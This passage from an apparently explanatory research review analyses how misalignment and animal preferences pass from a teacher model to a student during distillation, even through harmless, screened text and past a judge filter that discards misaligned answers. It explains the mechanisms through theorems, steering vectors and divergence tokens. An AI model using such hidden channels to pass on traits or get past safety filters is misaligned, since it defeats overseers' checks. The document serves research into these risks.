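Li and colleagues also found the teachers' scores more informative than Ding and Zhang's noise rates suggest. They averaged the token advantages over each answer, and a randomly chosen correct answer scored higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one about 73% of the time with JustRL as teacher and 75% with the larger model. The two studies used different models, but a score can easily be unreliable on the boxed result and still informative over the full answer.

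The studies appear to contradict each other on which tokens matter. Li and colleagues listed each model's 16 most likely tokens at every position. The tokens that appeared on both lists held 97% to 99% of the probability, and training on them alone gave nearly the full benefit. Training on tokens that appeared on only one list worked much worse. Ding and Zhang found that the learning came from the least likely fifth of the sampled tokens.

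Both findings can be true. Most sampled tokens have a probability close to 100%, so a token with a probability of 5% can be in the least likely fifth of sampled tokens and still be among both models' top 16. Ding and Zhang also found that their teacher-free method did substantially worse when it used only the least likely tenth.

Li and colleagues describe a self-reinforcing process among the tokens that are in both the student's and the teacher's top 16. Training raises the probability of those the teacher favours, and tokens that only the student favours drop out of its top 16. The overlap between the two lists rose from about 72% to more than 91%. This process reinforces single words, and it suggests a limit on how rare a harmful word can be and still be reinforced. A word to which the student gives a 5% probability could well be on both lists and become more likely, but one at 0.01% probably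 isn't on the student's list.

### A teacher that writes Spanish

Piskorz and colleagues tested a trait that the student would almost never show on its own. They told a teacher, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to write only in Spanish and gave it a correct worked example. The student, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, trained on multiple-choice science questions. They varied who wrote the training text, the direction of the KL divergence and the learning rate, for a total of eight set-ups with one run each. GPT-5 then judged which language the trained students used.

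Students trained on their own text with reverse KL mostly kept answering in English. Students trained with the other combinations of text and KL direction switched almost completely to Spanish, including those trained with reverse KL on the teacher's text or forward KL on their own text.

Piskorz and colleagues suggest that, despite its instruction, the teacher still gives English a high probability once an answer has begun in English. The student can then match the teacher without ever writing Spanish. The two-class model also predicts little push towards Spanish at the start of an answer if the student almost never starts in Spanish. If the student does so once in a million answers and the teacher 99% of the time (both invented numbers), the bracket is 18.4 but the push is only about 0.00002, some 7,600 times weaker than in the 5% example. Piskorz and colleagues' main experiments compared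 the models' full distributions, so the student presumably had the teacher's probabilities for Spanish words available and still didn't learn to use those words.

This is good evidence that on-policy reverse KL has trouble passing on behaviour that the student never samples, as the reinforcement account requires. It is weaker evidence about misalignment. The first few words mostly settle an answer's language, whereas harmful advice can enter at many points, and an aligned student gives such advice far more often than it answers in Spanish. The Spanish teacher was also a larger model following an instruction. A misaligned teacher is fine-tuned from the same starting point as the student, so its scores on ordinary English text could differ from the student's in ways that an instruction to write Spanish would not cause. The result therefore doesn't rule out the shift account for misalignment.

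### Predictions of the reinforcement account

If reinforcement causes the transfer, its speed should depend largely on how often the student gives misaligned answers to the training prompts at the start. Training on the 80 prompts that leave the most room for a harmful answer should pass on much more misalignment than training on the 80 that leave the least. In the two-class model, a student that starts at 1% misaligned answers gets only a third of the push towards misalignment that a student starting at 5% gets. A student that almost never misbehaves on the training prompts should stay aligned through a short run, however misaligned its teacher is.

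The misalignment rate on test questions should also rise slowly at first and then faster. Measuring it about every ten updates within the first epoch could show this. The share of misaligned rollouts in the training data should rise along with the test rate. If the test rate rose while the training rollouts stayed aligned, reinforcement of sampled answers would be a poor explanation.

Positive token advantages on words that lead into harmful advice should cause most of the transfer of misalignment. Setting those advantages to zero, while leaving the other scores unchanged, should therefore prevent most of it.

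Discarding whole misaligned answers before each update should have a similar effect. However, the filter that Askin and colleagues added to on-policy distillation hardly changed the misalignment rate, which counts against this prediction.

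## How could scores on harmless text make a student misaligned?

A language model produces every answer with the same weights, so training it on one kind of text can also change how it writes other kinds. A teacher fine-tuned on bad advice has slightly different weights from the student, which changes the probabilities it assigns to all text, including answers about homework or holidays. According to the shift account, training the student to match those probabilities could move its weights towards the teacher's and make the student's advice worse.

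### The theorem of Cloud and colleagues

The account's mathematical basis is a theorem from Cloud and colleagues' work on subliminal learning, which *Nature* published in 2026. The theorem assumes that teacher and student start from identical weights. The teacher takes one small gradient step on some training loss, which changes its weights by $\delta$. The student then takes one small gradient step towards the teacher's outputs on any inputs, even ones unrelated to the teacher's training.

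Under these assumptions, the student's step never points away from the teacher's. Let the matrix $J$ describe how the outputs change when the weights change. For a small $\delta$, the two models' outputs differ by $J\delta$. A student that minimises half the squared difference takes a step proportional to $J^\top J\delta$, and the overlap of that step with the teacher's is

$$\delta^\top (J^\top J\,\delta) = \lVert J\delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

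The overlap is zero only if $\delta$ has no effect on the outputs that the student copies. Otherwise the student moves partly in the teacher's direction. The teacher's step lowered the teacher's training loss, so a small enough student step with a positive overlap also lowers that loss slightly for the student, even though the student never trained on that task.

Cloud and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a small network that recognises handwritten digits. It has ten outputs for the digits and a few extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher trains on real digits using only the ten digit outputs, but the extra outputs also change because they depend on the same hidden layers. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) calls them ghost outputs because the teacher's training never gives them a target. The student starts from the teacher's initial weights and learns to match only the ghost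 outputs on images of random noise, so it never receives a digit or a label.

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated this experiment 100 times with three ghost outputs. The students recognised 55.3% of real digits on average, compared with about 10% for guessing, and individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%.

### Extending the theorem to on-policy distillation

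The theorem covers a student that copies outputs on given inputs. The extension to on-policy distillation below is a sketch, not a published result. Let the teacher's weights again differ from the student's by a small $\delta$, and let $g_t = \nabla \log \pi_s(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ be the gradient of the student's log-probability for a sampled token. To first order, the token advantage is

$$A_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_s(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \approx g_t^\top \delta$$

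On-policy distillation moves the weights along $A_t\, g_t$, which is approximately $g_t g_t^\top \delta$. Averaged over the student's rollouts, the step is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A_t\, g_t\Big] \approx F\delta, \qquad F = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t g_t g_t^\top\Big]$$

$F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly small weight changes alter the student's probabilities on its own text. It is positive semi-definite, meaning that the overlap between $\delta$ and $F\delta$ can't be negative:

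$$\delta^\top F \delta = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t (g_t^\top \delta)^2\Big] \approx \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A_t^2\Big] \ge 0$$

Each token therefore moves the student towards the teacher in proportion to the square of its advantage, regardless of whether the advantage is positive or negative or whether the token is harmful. In the runner's answer "You can rest today", the tokens "can" and "rest" had advantages of +0.69 and −0.92. The squares are about 0.5 and 0.8, so both tokens push the student towards the teacher, although "can" becomes more likely and "rest" less likely. These figures only illustrate the pattern, because the advantages are too large for the approximation to be accurate.

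This derivation uses the token-level estimate, as Askin and colleagues do in practice. The exact gradient gives the same $F$, because the products of gradients from different positions average to zero.

Discarding some rollouts replaces $F$ with

$$F_{\text{kept}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[k(y)\sum_t g_t g_t^\top\Big]$$

where $k(y)$ is 1 for a kept rollout and 0 for a discarded one. This matrix is also positive semi-definite. A filter can therefore change the size and direction of the step, but it can't turn the step away from the teacher. A perfect filter that removed every misaligned answer would still leave a student that moves towards a misaligned teacher, unless the advantages on the remaining text were all zero.

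How far the student moves along each part of $\delta$ depends on how much that part affects its text. If $F$ stayed constant, $n$ steps with learning rate $\eta$ would close a share $1-(1-\eta\lambda)^n$ of the gap along a direction in which $F$ has strength $\lambda$. Over 450 updates, the most that fit into Askin and colleagues' three epochs, the student would close 99% of the gap if $\eta\lambda = 0.01$ but only about 4% if $\eta\lambda = 0.0001$. It wouldn't move at all along a direction that has no effect on its text.

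### What the derivation doesn't prove

A student can move towards a misaligned teacher's weights without becoming more misaligned. Suppose one weight controls a model's tone and another its harmfulness, and the teacher is 0.1 higher than the student on both. The log-probability of some harmless token rises by 2 for each unit of the tone weight and falls by 1 for each unit of the harmfulness weight. The token's advantage is then $0.2 - 0.1 = 0.1$, and the update is proportional to $0.1 \times (2, -1) = (0.2, -0.1)$. This update overlaps positively with the teacher's difference from the student, but it lowers the harmfulness weight. Averaging over many different tokens makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

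The original theorem has a similar gap. It guarantees that the student gets better at the task the teacher was trained on. For Askin and colleagues' teachers, that task was predicting bad answers written by Gemini. A student could improve at this by copying the length or tone of those answers but not their harmful content.

The approximation also holds only if the models differ slightly, and Askin and colleagues' teachers may have differed too much from their students, since they gave misaligned answers about half the time. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes the original proof as a local statement about the student's first update. As the teacher moves away from the shared starting point, its outputs at first give the student a clearer signal. When it moves further, many different weight changes can reproduce similar outputs, so the student may recover a smaller part of the teacher's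 change.

Larger differences also complicate filtering. In the two-class model, the negative scores on ordinary answers already provide part of the push towards misalignment. A misaligned teacher could therefore pass on some misalignment despite a perfect filter, even without a shared direction in the weights.

Finally, the derivation assumes plain gradient descent on the same weights that the teacher changed, but Askin and colleagues trained a new low-rank correction for each student. Both a low-rank correction and an adaptive optimiser such as Adam, which scales each weight's updates separately, turn the step into $PF\delta$, where $P$ is another positive semi-definite matrix. The overlap of this step with $\delta$ can be negative, so the weights are no longer guaranteed to move towards the teacher's. A small enough step still reduces the mismatch between the models' probabilities on the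 training text, because $(F\delta)^\top P(F\delta)$ is never negative.

### Gradient alignment over many steps

Kitkana and Arora tested whether the one-step theorem holds over a full training run of the digit classifier. At every step, they compared the gradient for matching the ghost outputs with the gradient for recognising digits. The cosine between the two gradients was positive on 78% of steps but averaged only 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. This average is small but probably not noise, because the network has about 270,000 weights, and two random directions in a space with that many dimensions typically have a cosine about 0.002 above or below 0.

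To test whether the overlap caused the learning, Kitkana and Arora subtracted the component along the digit gradient from the student's gradient whenever the two gradients overlapped positively. Average accuracy fell from 55.3% to 10.1%, close to guessing, while the student learned to match the ghost outputs as quickly as before. This shows that a tiny part of each update can transmit the whole trait. Because the subtraction prevents any direct improvement at digits by design, the new finding is that indirect effects from the curvature of the loss didn't make up for it.

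They also tried a milder remedy called liminal training, which penalises the student for departing from its starting outputs. The penalty was at full strength for the first of five epochs and then faded to zero. It reduced the alignment early in training, but the students still reached 49.0%. Learning slowed at first and sped up as the penalty faded.

These results make persistence over many steps plausible, but only for a small network that copies three numbers. A language model has far more weights and is trained on a large amount of text, and nobody has defined a gradient for misalignment as clearly as the gradient for labelled digits.

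### A single steering vector

In a more specific version of the shift account, most of the relevant change is a single vector. A language model keeps a list of a few thousand numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and each layer adds to those numbers. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to the residual stream to change the model's behaviour, for example to make it favour cats.

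Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, studied subliminal learning in two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4b-it. Following the design of Cloud and colleagues' owl experiment, they gave the teacher an instruction such as "You love cats" and fine-tuned the student on 10,000 number sequences. They defined the teacher vector as the average change that the instruction caused in the residual stream, and the student vector as the average change that fine-tuning caused there, measured with a neutral instruction.

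During training, the students' change became more similar to the teacher vector. For a control student trained on ordinary number sequences, the cosine similarity stayed at about 0.1. When Blank and colleagues added the student vector to the original model, it showed much of the preference without any fine-tuning. Resetting the student's activations along that vector to their original values removed more than half of the preference. When they removed the teacher vector while the teacher wrote its numbers, the student trained on those numbers acquired almost none of the preference.

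They also tested preferences for 16 animals. A preference was generally more likely to transfer if the steering vector for that animal worked well (rank correlation 0.75). Steering had no effect for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, and students acquired none of those preferences. Random vectors also passed from teacher to student, but they brought no recognisable trait. In this account, the student always copies the vector, but the trait appears only if the vector has a meaning in the model.

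*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) found a looser match between student and teacher. Across 30 students covering six traits, the cosine similarity between a constant vector from each student and the direction of its teacher's instruction averaged 0.63. The students moved 26% of the way along the teacher's direction.

A steering vector would help to connect a change in weights to a change in behaviour. Adding one vector everywhere changes both a model's choice of numbers and its answers about animals. Likewise, a vector that makes a teacher give harmful advice could affect the teacher's scores on ordinary text. If teacher and student differ by a vector $v$, the advantage of a token is approximately $u_t^\top v$, where $u_t$ is the gradient of the token's log-probability with respect to that vector. The average push on the student's vector is then $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t u_t u_t^\top]\,v$.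 This has the same form as $F\delta$, but in a few thousand dimensions instead of millions or billions.

It is not known whether Askin and colleagues' students learn such a vector. Blank and colleagues trained students on teacher-written text, mostly to pass on animal preferences. Their results were similar when they fine-tuned the teacher instead of instructing it, which is closer to how the misaligned teachers were made.

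### Divergence tokens

Steering vectors describe what changes inside the student. According to Blank and colleagues, Schrodi and colleagues traced the signal behind subliminal learning to divergence tokens, a sparse set of positions in the text where teachers with different traits would predict different next tokens. Schrodi and colleagues also found that an animal preference still transferred when they trained only on numbers without links to animal names. This counts against an earlier explanation, that raising the probability of certain numbers also raises the probability of particular animal names.

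*Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) tested how much depends on these tokens. The experiment left out of the loss the first token in each example at which the teacher differed from the untrained student. The table shows the measured gap in preference:

| Training examples | Gap with all tokens | Gap without the first divergence token | Reduction |
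|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 1.10 | 45% |
| 20,000 | 6.70 | 4.80 | 28% |
| 60,000 | 8.50 | 7.10 | 16% |

The omitted tokens made up less than 6% of the total, so they had a disproportionate effect in the smallest set. But most of the preference remained in the larger sets. Part of what remained could be due to later divergence tokens in the same example, which stayed in the loss.

The derivation for on-policy distillation also implies that a few tokens should produce most of the push towards the teacher. A token's push grows with the square of its advantage, so one token with an advantage of 1 counts as much as 10,000 tokens with an advantage of 0.01. Ding and Zhang found that more than half of the tokens in their mathematics runs had advantages smaller than 0.0001. If misaligned teachers produce a similar pattern, a small fraction of the harmless text could be responsible for most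 of the shift. Those tokens could be words that wouldn't look suspicious to a reader, such as "can" or "should", in places where the teacher and student tend to choose different words.

### Animal preferences in on-policy distillation

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested subliminal learning with on-policy distillation. Most of their experiments used Pythia-160M, a research model with 160 million parameters and no training as an assistant. They made each teacher by fine-tuning the model on about 8,000 synthetic documents that mention in passing how much people love a certain animal, such as the bear.

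The student received the first 64 tokens of ordinary documents from the Pile, the text collection used to pretrain Pythia, and wrote continuations of up to 128 tokens. Training took 625 steps with 32 continuations each. The loss at every position was the reverse KL divergence between the student's and teacher's full distributions. Control students had teachers fine-tuned on similar documents without animals. Tang and colleagues measured the preference by taking the probability of the animal's name after 50 phrases such as "My top pick for favorite animal is the".

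The text was strictly screened for references to animals. No prompt could name any of 98 animals, and the loss excluded any continuation that contained an animal's name, a related word such as "cub" or a general term such as "wildlife". In a check covering four animals, the screen removed about 25% of the students' continuations but only 4% of the controls'. The students' share grew during training, which suggests that they increasingly wrote about the animal even though the loss excluded those continuations. A language model then judged samples of the text that had passed and found references to the animal in 0.29% of the students' continuations and 0.09% of the controls', so the screen let few references through.

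The preferences still transferred. When the teacher and student had the same base model, the probability of the animal's name rose by a median of 9 to 31 percentage points over the controls after 5,024 continuations, depending on the animal. The highest medians, reached after 20,000 to 60,000 continuations, were 16 to 43 points. Distillation also made the students worse at predicting ordinary text, but the controls got worse by about the same amount.

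Every student still acquired the preference for bears when Tang and colleagues replaced the student's own continuations with the real ones from the Pile, using either direction of the KL divergence. The feedback loop in the reinforcement account, in which the student writes more and more of what the teacher rewards, cannot occur on fixed text. In a related experiment on fixed text, a few hundred distinct passages, repeated many times, produced about 90% as much transfer as 20,000 passages, so Askin and colleagues' 240 prompts are not obviously too few for this kind of learning.

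The strength of the teacher's own preference didn't determine how much of it the student acquired. Teachers whose documents mentioned bears near the beginning were about as biased as those whose documents mentioned them near the end, but passed on much less of the bias. First-person documents made the teacher more biased than third-person documents did, but reduced the transfer. Tang and colleagues suggest that how a preference appears in the training documents affects the teacher's probabilities in ways that its preference score doesn't measure. That fits the shift account, in which the teacher passes on its traits through its scores on ordinary text. A teacher's misalignment rate may likewise not fully predict how misaligned its students will become.

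### Transfer between models with different weights

If the transfer depends on shared weights, it should fail between unrelated models. Blank and colleagues predicted this because different models represent the same concept in different directions. Their steering vectors helped a model predict its own number sequences, but vectors from OLMo worsened predictions of Qwen's numbers. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) also reports much weaker transfer between different models than within one model.

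Tang and colleagues tested the question with number sequences written by the teacher, in thousands of runs with varied training settings. They counted the students whose preference exceeded that of every comparable control. The rows for Pythia are:

| Teacher's and student's base models | Students above every control | Median gain among those students (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
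| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |

Transfer between unrelated models is well above chance but usually weak. Shared weights clearly help transfer when the student learns from numbers.

The pattern disappeared in on-policy distillation. Every student exceeded its matched control, whether or not it shared a base model with its teacher, and sharing one gave no consistent advantage. Tang and colleagues then tested the preference for bears in pairs of models from different sizes and families. It transferred in 26 of 30 pairs, including between Pythia and AMD-OLMo-1B and between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. In all four failures, the student was Pythia-160M and the teacher had at least a billion parameters. In 13 of the 30 pairs, the student acquired a stronger preference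 than it did from a teacher built on its own base model. In five of those 13, it did so even though the teacher built on a different model was less biased.

Transfer also depended on which model was the teacher. Pythia-160M passed the preference to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters but acquired little from any of them. Tang and colleagues found a similar asymmetry when they distilled between checkpoints saved during pretraining. A teacher from step 2,000 could pass on the preference to students from later steps, but later teachers, though more strongly biased, passed on almost nothing to a student from step 2,000. A model's ability to pass on a preference therefore seems to develop separately from its ability to acquire one.

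The theorem can't explain these results, so transfer must also happen in at least one other way. Two models of different sizes have no common set of weights, so there is no small $\delta$ between them and the advantage can't be written as $g_t^\top\delta$. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) likewise notes that explanations based on a shared starting point don't apply to transfer between models.

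For number sequences, part of that route may simply be how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues recorded how often each number came first in the teacher's sequences, then drew new numbers at random with the same frequencies. Students trained on these random numbers acquired 40% to 92% as much of the preference as students trained on the real sequences in Pythia, and 5% to 36% as much in OLMo. In earlier experiments on larger, instruction-tuned models, shuffling a teacher's numbers removed most of the transfer, so the importance of frequencies varies between models.

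The experiments also weaken the case for two conditions from the steering-vector work. Blank and colleagues had found subliminal learning only with low-rank training and concluded that it needs an adaptive optimiser. But Pythia-160M acquired preferences with plain gradient descent on all its weights, at a much higher learning rate.

### Removing animal names from the loss

Even after the text is screened, the student still trains on the teacher's probabilities. After "we walked into the woods and saw a", the teacher's distribution includes a probability for "bear", and a full-vocabulary loss compares it with the student's even if the student writes "house". Over thousands of positions, the student can learn directly to make "bear" more likely.

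To test this route, Tang and colleagues switched to a forward KL loss that uses only the teacher's $K$ most likely tokens at each position. Keeping 5 to 30 tokens gave more transfer than keeping all 50,304. After the teacher was fine-tuned on the bear documents, bear-related tokens were still rare among its ten most likely tokens, but they appeared there over a hundred times as often as before.

They then removed 43 tokens from both models' distributions, covering the names of ten animals in singular and plural, with and without capitals. With $K = 10$, transfer dropped sharply. It stayed above the controls when the teacher and student were both Pythia-160M, but almost none remained when the student was the larger Pythia-410M.

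The effect may have spread by two routes. The teacher's probabilities for animal names can affect any student with the same vocabulary. The effect that remains after those names are removed may need shared weights, as the theorem would predict, since it nearly vanished between the two different models. But the evidence for this explanation is weak. The same-model result comes from only three students. Some spellings, such as "Bears" without a space before it, consist of two tokens and stayed in the loss, as did related words such as "cub". Tang and colleagues say that some of the remaining tokens may be close in meaning to the animals.

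### Full-vocabulary and sampled-token scores

*Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes full-vocabulary on-policy distillation from the sampled-token version, in which the teacher scores only the token that the student picked. The two versions give the same update when averaged over everything the student might pick. With screening, they no longer do, because screening removes the samples in which the student picked the revealing word.

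In an invented example, the student gives "bear" a probability of 0.01% at some position in an ordinary text, and the teacher gives it 1%. The other tokens share the rest in the same proportions in both models. With full-vocabulary scores, the push on "bear" is about 0.00046, using the formula that Piskorz and colleagues derived, $\pi_s(v)[A(v)-\bar A]$. With sampled-token scores and a screen that discards every text containing "bear", the teacher scores only other tokens. Each has an advantage of about −0.01, because the teacher gives "bear" more of the total probability than the student does. The update makes the sampled tokens slightly less likely, and a little of the freed probability goes to "bear". This push is about 0.000001, which is about 460 times weaker.

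Full-vocabulary scores can pass on a trait directly, because they also cover words that never appear in the text. Sampled-token scores on screened text pass on almost nothing this way, so any substantial transfer has to happen because changing the student's weights for one output also changes its other outputs.

This limits what Tang and colleagues' results imply about misalignment. Askin and colleagues used sampled-token scores for on-policy distillation, so the student never received the teacher's probability for a harmful word it hadn't written. Tang and colleagues' 26 successful pairs therefore don't show that misalignment would cross between unrelated models in Askin and colleagues' set-up. They also don't show that shared weights are unimportant there, because the direct leak could have hidden the advantage of sharing them. Askin and colleagues' off-policy students received full distributions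 but ended up about as misaligned as the on-policy ones, so a direct leak is unlikely to be the main cause of their results.

Unlike an animal, misalignment also has no short list of words that name it. Harmful advice often combines ordinary words in a harmful way, such as "you can stop taking it". A student could write each of those words in harmless answers, where the teacher would score them. A direct leak is therefore harder to distinguish from a shift through shared weights for misalignment than for bears.

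Experiments on mathematics problems provide some evidence that sampled-token scores pass on general habits. Yang and colleagues picked 7,000 problems that two teachers had both failed and 7,000 that both had solved, based on one attempt per problem. They then distilled the teacher JustRL-1.5B into the student R1-Distill-1.5B, a pair that had also worked for Li and colleagues. The student's average over six benchmarks rose from 25.5% to 31.6% with the failed problems and to 29.9% with the solved ones. With a 7-billion-parameter teacher, the student didn't improve with either set. A different student, Qwen3-1.7B, improved from 13.0% to about 26.5% with either set when it had a suitable teacher.

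Yang and colleagues conclude that the student learns a general way of reasoning, including when to keep several options open. What it learned evidently didn't depend on whether the teacher could solve the training problems. This supports the idea that scores on one kind of text can convey a broad tendency. But the students were both trained and tested on mathematics, and those tasks are much more alike than harmless and dangerous answers are.

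### Predictions of the shift account

If the shift account is right, misalignment should rise immediately, without the slow start that reinforcement predicts, and then rise more slowly as the student approaches the teacher. Some delay is still possible, because a steady change in the weights may have to pass a threshold before the judge scores an answer as misaligned.

How much misalignment transfers should depend on the teacher's scores on harmless text. For each of Askin and colleagues' 12 teachers, researchers could measure the average squared advantage on an untrained student's harmless answers and compare it with the misalignment that the students later show. The summarization teachers, which passed on the least misalignment, should have the smallest values. The test is rough because large advantages could also reflect differences in style.

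Training on the 80 prompts that leave little room for harmful answers should transfer a good deal of misalignment if the teacher's scores on the student's answers differ enough from the student's own probabilities. Setting the largest advantages in harmless answers to zero should reduce the transfer much more than doing the same for recognisably harmful words, which should make little difference. Discarding misaligned rollouts should also preserve most of the transfer, as it did for Askin and colleagues.

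Changing the base model should matter more with sampled-token scores than it did in Tang and colleagues' full-vocabulary experiments. If they repeated their 30 pairs with sampled-token scores and the same screen, students that share a base model with their teacher should acquire clearly more of the preference than the others.

If this account is right, the student's activations on neutral prompts should also shift, on average, in the same direction as the teacher's early in training, before misaligned answers become common in the rollouts. If a single steering vector accounts for the effect, removing it from the trained student should make the student's advice safer, and adding it to the original model should make that model's advice worse.

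## Does discarding misaligned answers stop the transfer?

Discarding misaligned answers did not stop the transfer in the one direct test. Askin and colleagues discarded the students' misaligned answers before every update, and the students still became as misaligned as they did without the filter. A teacher can therefore pass on its misalignment through its scores on acceptable answers. The role of misaligned answers in ordinary training is less clear, and they may still cause much of the transfer there.

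### The filtering test

The filtered runs used the same kind of teachers and the same benign prompts as the main experiment. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored each of the student's answers for alignment and coherence, and Askin and colleagues trained the student only on answers that scored above 60 out of 100 on both. Between 80% and 85% of the answers passed, so with 1,200 rollouts in an epoch the filter would remove 180 to 240.

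This limit is much stricter than the final test's alignment threshold of 30, so the filter also removes careless answers that score 45. If those answers stayed in, reinforcing them could still explain the transfer.

After three epochs, the misalignment rates were:

| Final misalignment rate (%) | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-14B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the filter | 39.6 | 37.6 | 33.8 |
| Without the filter | 39.3 | 36.8 | 34.4 |
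| Difference | +0.3 | +0.8 | −0.6 |

The filtered students were slightly more misaligned on two of the three models and slightly less on the third. As with the other students, their misalignment spread more evenly across topics than across tasks.

Askin and colleagues conclude that on-policy distillation is "not driven solely by reinforcing rare explicit misalignment", and attribute the transfer to a broader shift of the student's distribution. The filtered runs show that acceptable answers are enough to produce the effect, but they don't show that misaligned answers contribute nothing when the student does train on them. Misaligned answers could, for example, speed up the transfer without changing the final level of misalignment.

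### The filter in the two-class model

The two-class model of reinforcement behaves like that bath. The calculation below is not from a published paper. As before, $p$ and $q$ are the student's and the teacher's probabilities of a misaligned answer. A perfect filter removes every misaligned answer and leaves only the push from ordinary ones:

$$(1-p)\cdot(-p)\cdot\log\frac{1-q}{1-p} \;=\; p(1-p)\,\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

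At $p = 5\%$ and $q = 50\%$, this is 0.030, compared with 0.140 without the filter, so about 22% of the push remains. It remains even though the student never trains on a misaligned answer, because the teacher scores ordinary answers negatively, and in this model the probability they lose can only go to misaligned answers.

The remaining push is positive whenever $p$ is below $q$ and reaches zero when they are equal. Filtered and unfiltered students therefore end at the same rate if they train for long enough. The filter also matters less as the student approaches the teacher:

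| Student's misalignment rate $p$ | Push without the filter | Push with a perfect filter | Share that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.045 | 0.007 | 15% |
| 5% | 0.140 | 0.030 | 22% |
| 18% | 0.224 | 0.073 | 33% |
| 40% | 0.097 | 0.044 | 45% |

This simple version of reinforcement would therefore also produce equal end points eventually, but the filtered student would get there more slowly. If the log-odds move in proportion to the push, it takes about 3.3 times as long as an unfiltered student to climb from 5% to 40%.

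Askin and colleagues report the rate after each epoch only for unfiltered runs, so the filtered and unfiltered runs can't be compared epoch by epoch. But the runs lasted only three epochs, so the final rates still provide some evidence about speed. If filtering slowed the transfer 3.3-fold, three filtered epochs would have about the same effect as 0.9 of an unfiltered epoch. After one unfiltered epoch, the Llama and Qwen students were both about seven points below their third-epoch rates. The filtered students should therefore have finished at least seven points behind the unfiltered ones, but they finished level.

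This is only moderate evidence against the two-class model, because the training used AdamW, an optimiser that divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients. If filtering shrinks the gradients, AdamW partly compensates, so the delay could be much shorter than that model predicts.

The size of the remaining push also depends on how often the teacher gives misaligned answers to the training prompts. The 50% figure comes from test questions that tend to elicit such answers. If the rate on the training prompts were only 20%, a perfect filter would leave 11% of the push at $p = 5\%$. In the earlier example of a screened animal name, the teacher gave "bear" a probability of only 1%, and screening made the push hundreds of times weaker.

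The remaining push comes from the teacher's scores on harmless text, as in the shift account, but it only raises the probability of text the student might already have written. The filtering result is consistent with both this effect and a shift through shared weights.

### Why the form of the update matters

Many reinforcement-learning programs subtract the batch's average score from each score to make the updates less noisy. This doesn't change the average update in ordinary on-policy training, but it does after filtering.

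Let $k(y)$ be 1 for an answer that passes the filter and 0 for one that fails, and let $\bar{A}_k$ be the average advantage of the answers that pass. The expected update splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[k\,A\,\nabla\log\pi_s\big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}\big[k\,(A-\bar{A}_k)\,\nabla\log\pi_s\big] \;+\; \bar{A}_k\,\nabla P(\text{pass})$$

The last term appears because the average of $k\,\nabla\log\pi_s$ over the student's answers is the gradient of the probability that an answer passes. The term vanishes without a filter, because every answer passes and that probability is always 1. When there is a filter and $\bar{A}_k$ is negative, the term makes the student less likely to write answers that pass.

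In the two-class model, all ordinary answers have the same advantage, so the first part is zero and the remaining push comes entirely from the last term. Subtracting the batch average removes that term. A student trained with perfect filtering would then stay at 5%, and any misalignment it acquired would have to come from something the two-class model leaves out, such as weights that affect both harmless and harmful text.

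A constant in the exact gradient has an equally large effect on filtered samples. Askin and colleagues derive a formula that adds 1 to the summed difference in log-probabilities, but drop the 1 because it has no effect on average over the student's own samples. In the two-class model with filtering, keeping the 1 would give a push of 0.078, more than twice the 0.030, and the student would settle at 82% misaligned answers, far above its teacher. The real filtered students ended well below their teachers.

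In the token-level estimate that Askin and colleagues use, the remaining push occurs at forks in the answer, such as the choice between "rest" and "sprint" in the runner example. Suppose "rest" has an advantage of −0.64 and the other 255 tokens of the answer have advantages of zero. The average over all tokens is −0.0025, so subtracting it leaves nearly the whole push in place. Only subtracting an average taken separately at that fork would remove it. The remaining push was therefore probably present in the filtered runs, unless their code centred the scores separately at each fork.

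A different kind of filter would block this route. *When Teacher Guidance Misleads* (2026) describes on-policy distillation that discards an answer when the teacher's total score for it disagrees with an outcome reward, which marks the answer as correct or incorrect. For example, it discards a correct answer that the teacher scores down. The method needs only one rollout per prompt and reuses the teacher's scores, so it adds no sampling or teacher evaluations.

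In the two-class model, with a reward for aligned answers, such a filter would discard every answer while the student is safer than its teacher, because the teacher gives misaligned answers positive scores and ordinary answers negative ones. Real answers vary more, and many harmless ones would probably have a positive total score and stay in training. *When Teacher Guidance Misleads* uses the filter to guide students towards correct answers. Using the filter against misalignment would require a reliable judge of harm.

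### What the judge removed

The share of clearly misaligned answers among the discarded 15% to 20% is unknown. Some answers will have failed only on coherence, possibly including answers cut off at the 256-token limit. The reported range also doesn't show whether the discarded share grew as the students became more misaligned.

At most a fifth of the training answers failed either threshold, yet after training the same students gave misaligned answers to 34% to 40% of the test questions, even under a much looser threshold. Either the students behaved better on the training prompts than on the test questions, or the judge was more lenient with the training answers.

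If the judge worked well, the result is hard to explain by reinforcement, whether the discarded answers were mostly incoherent or mostly misaligned. If most were incoherent, the student sampled few misaligned answers, so even unfiltered training had few to reinforce. If most were misaligned, the filter removed many misaligned answers, yet the final rate of misalignment didn't fall.

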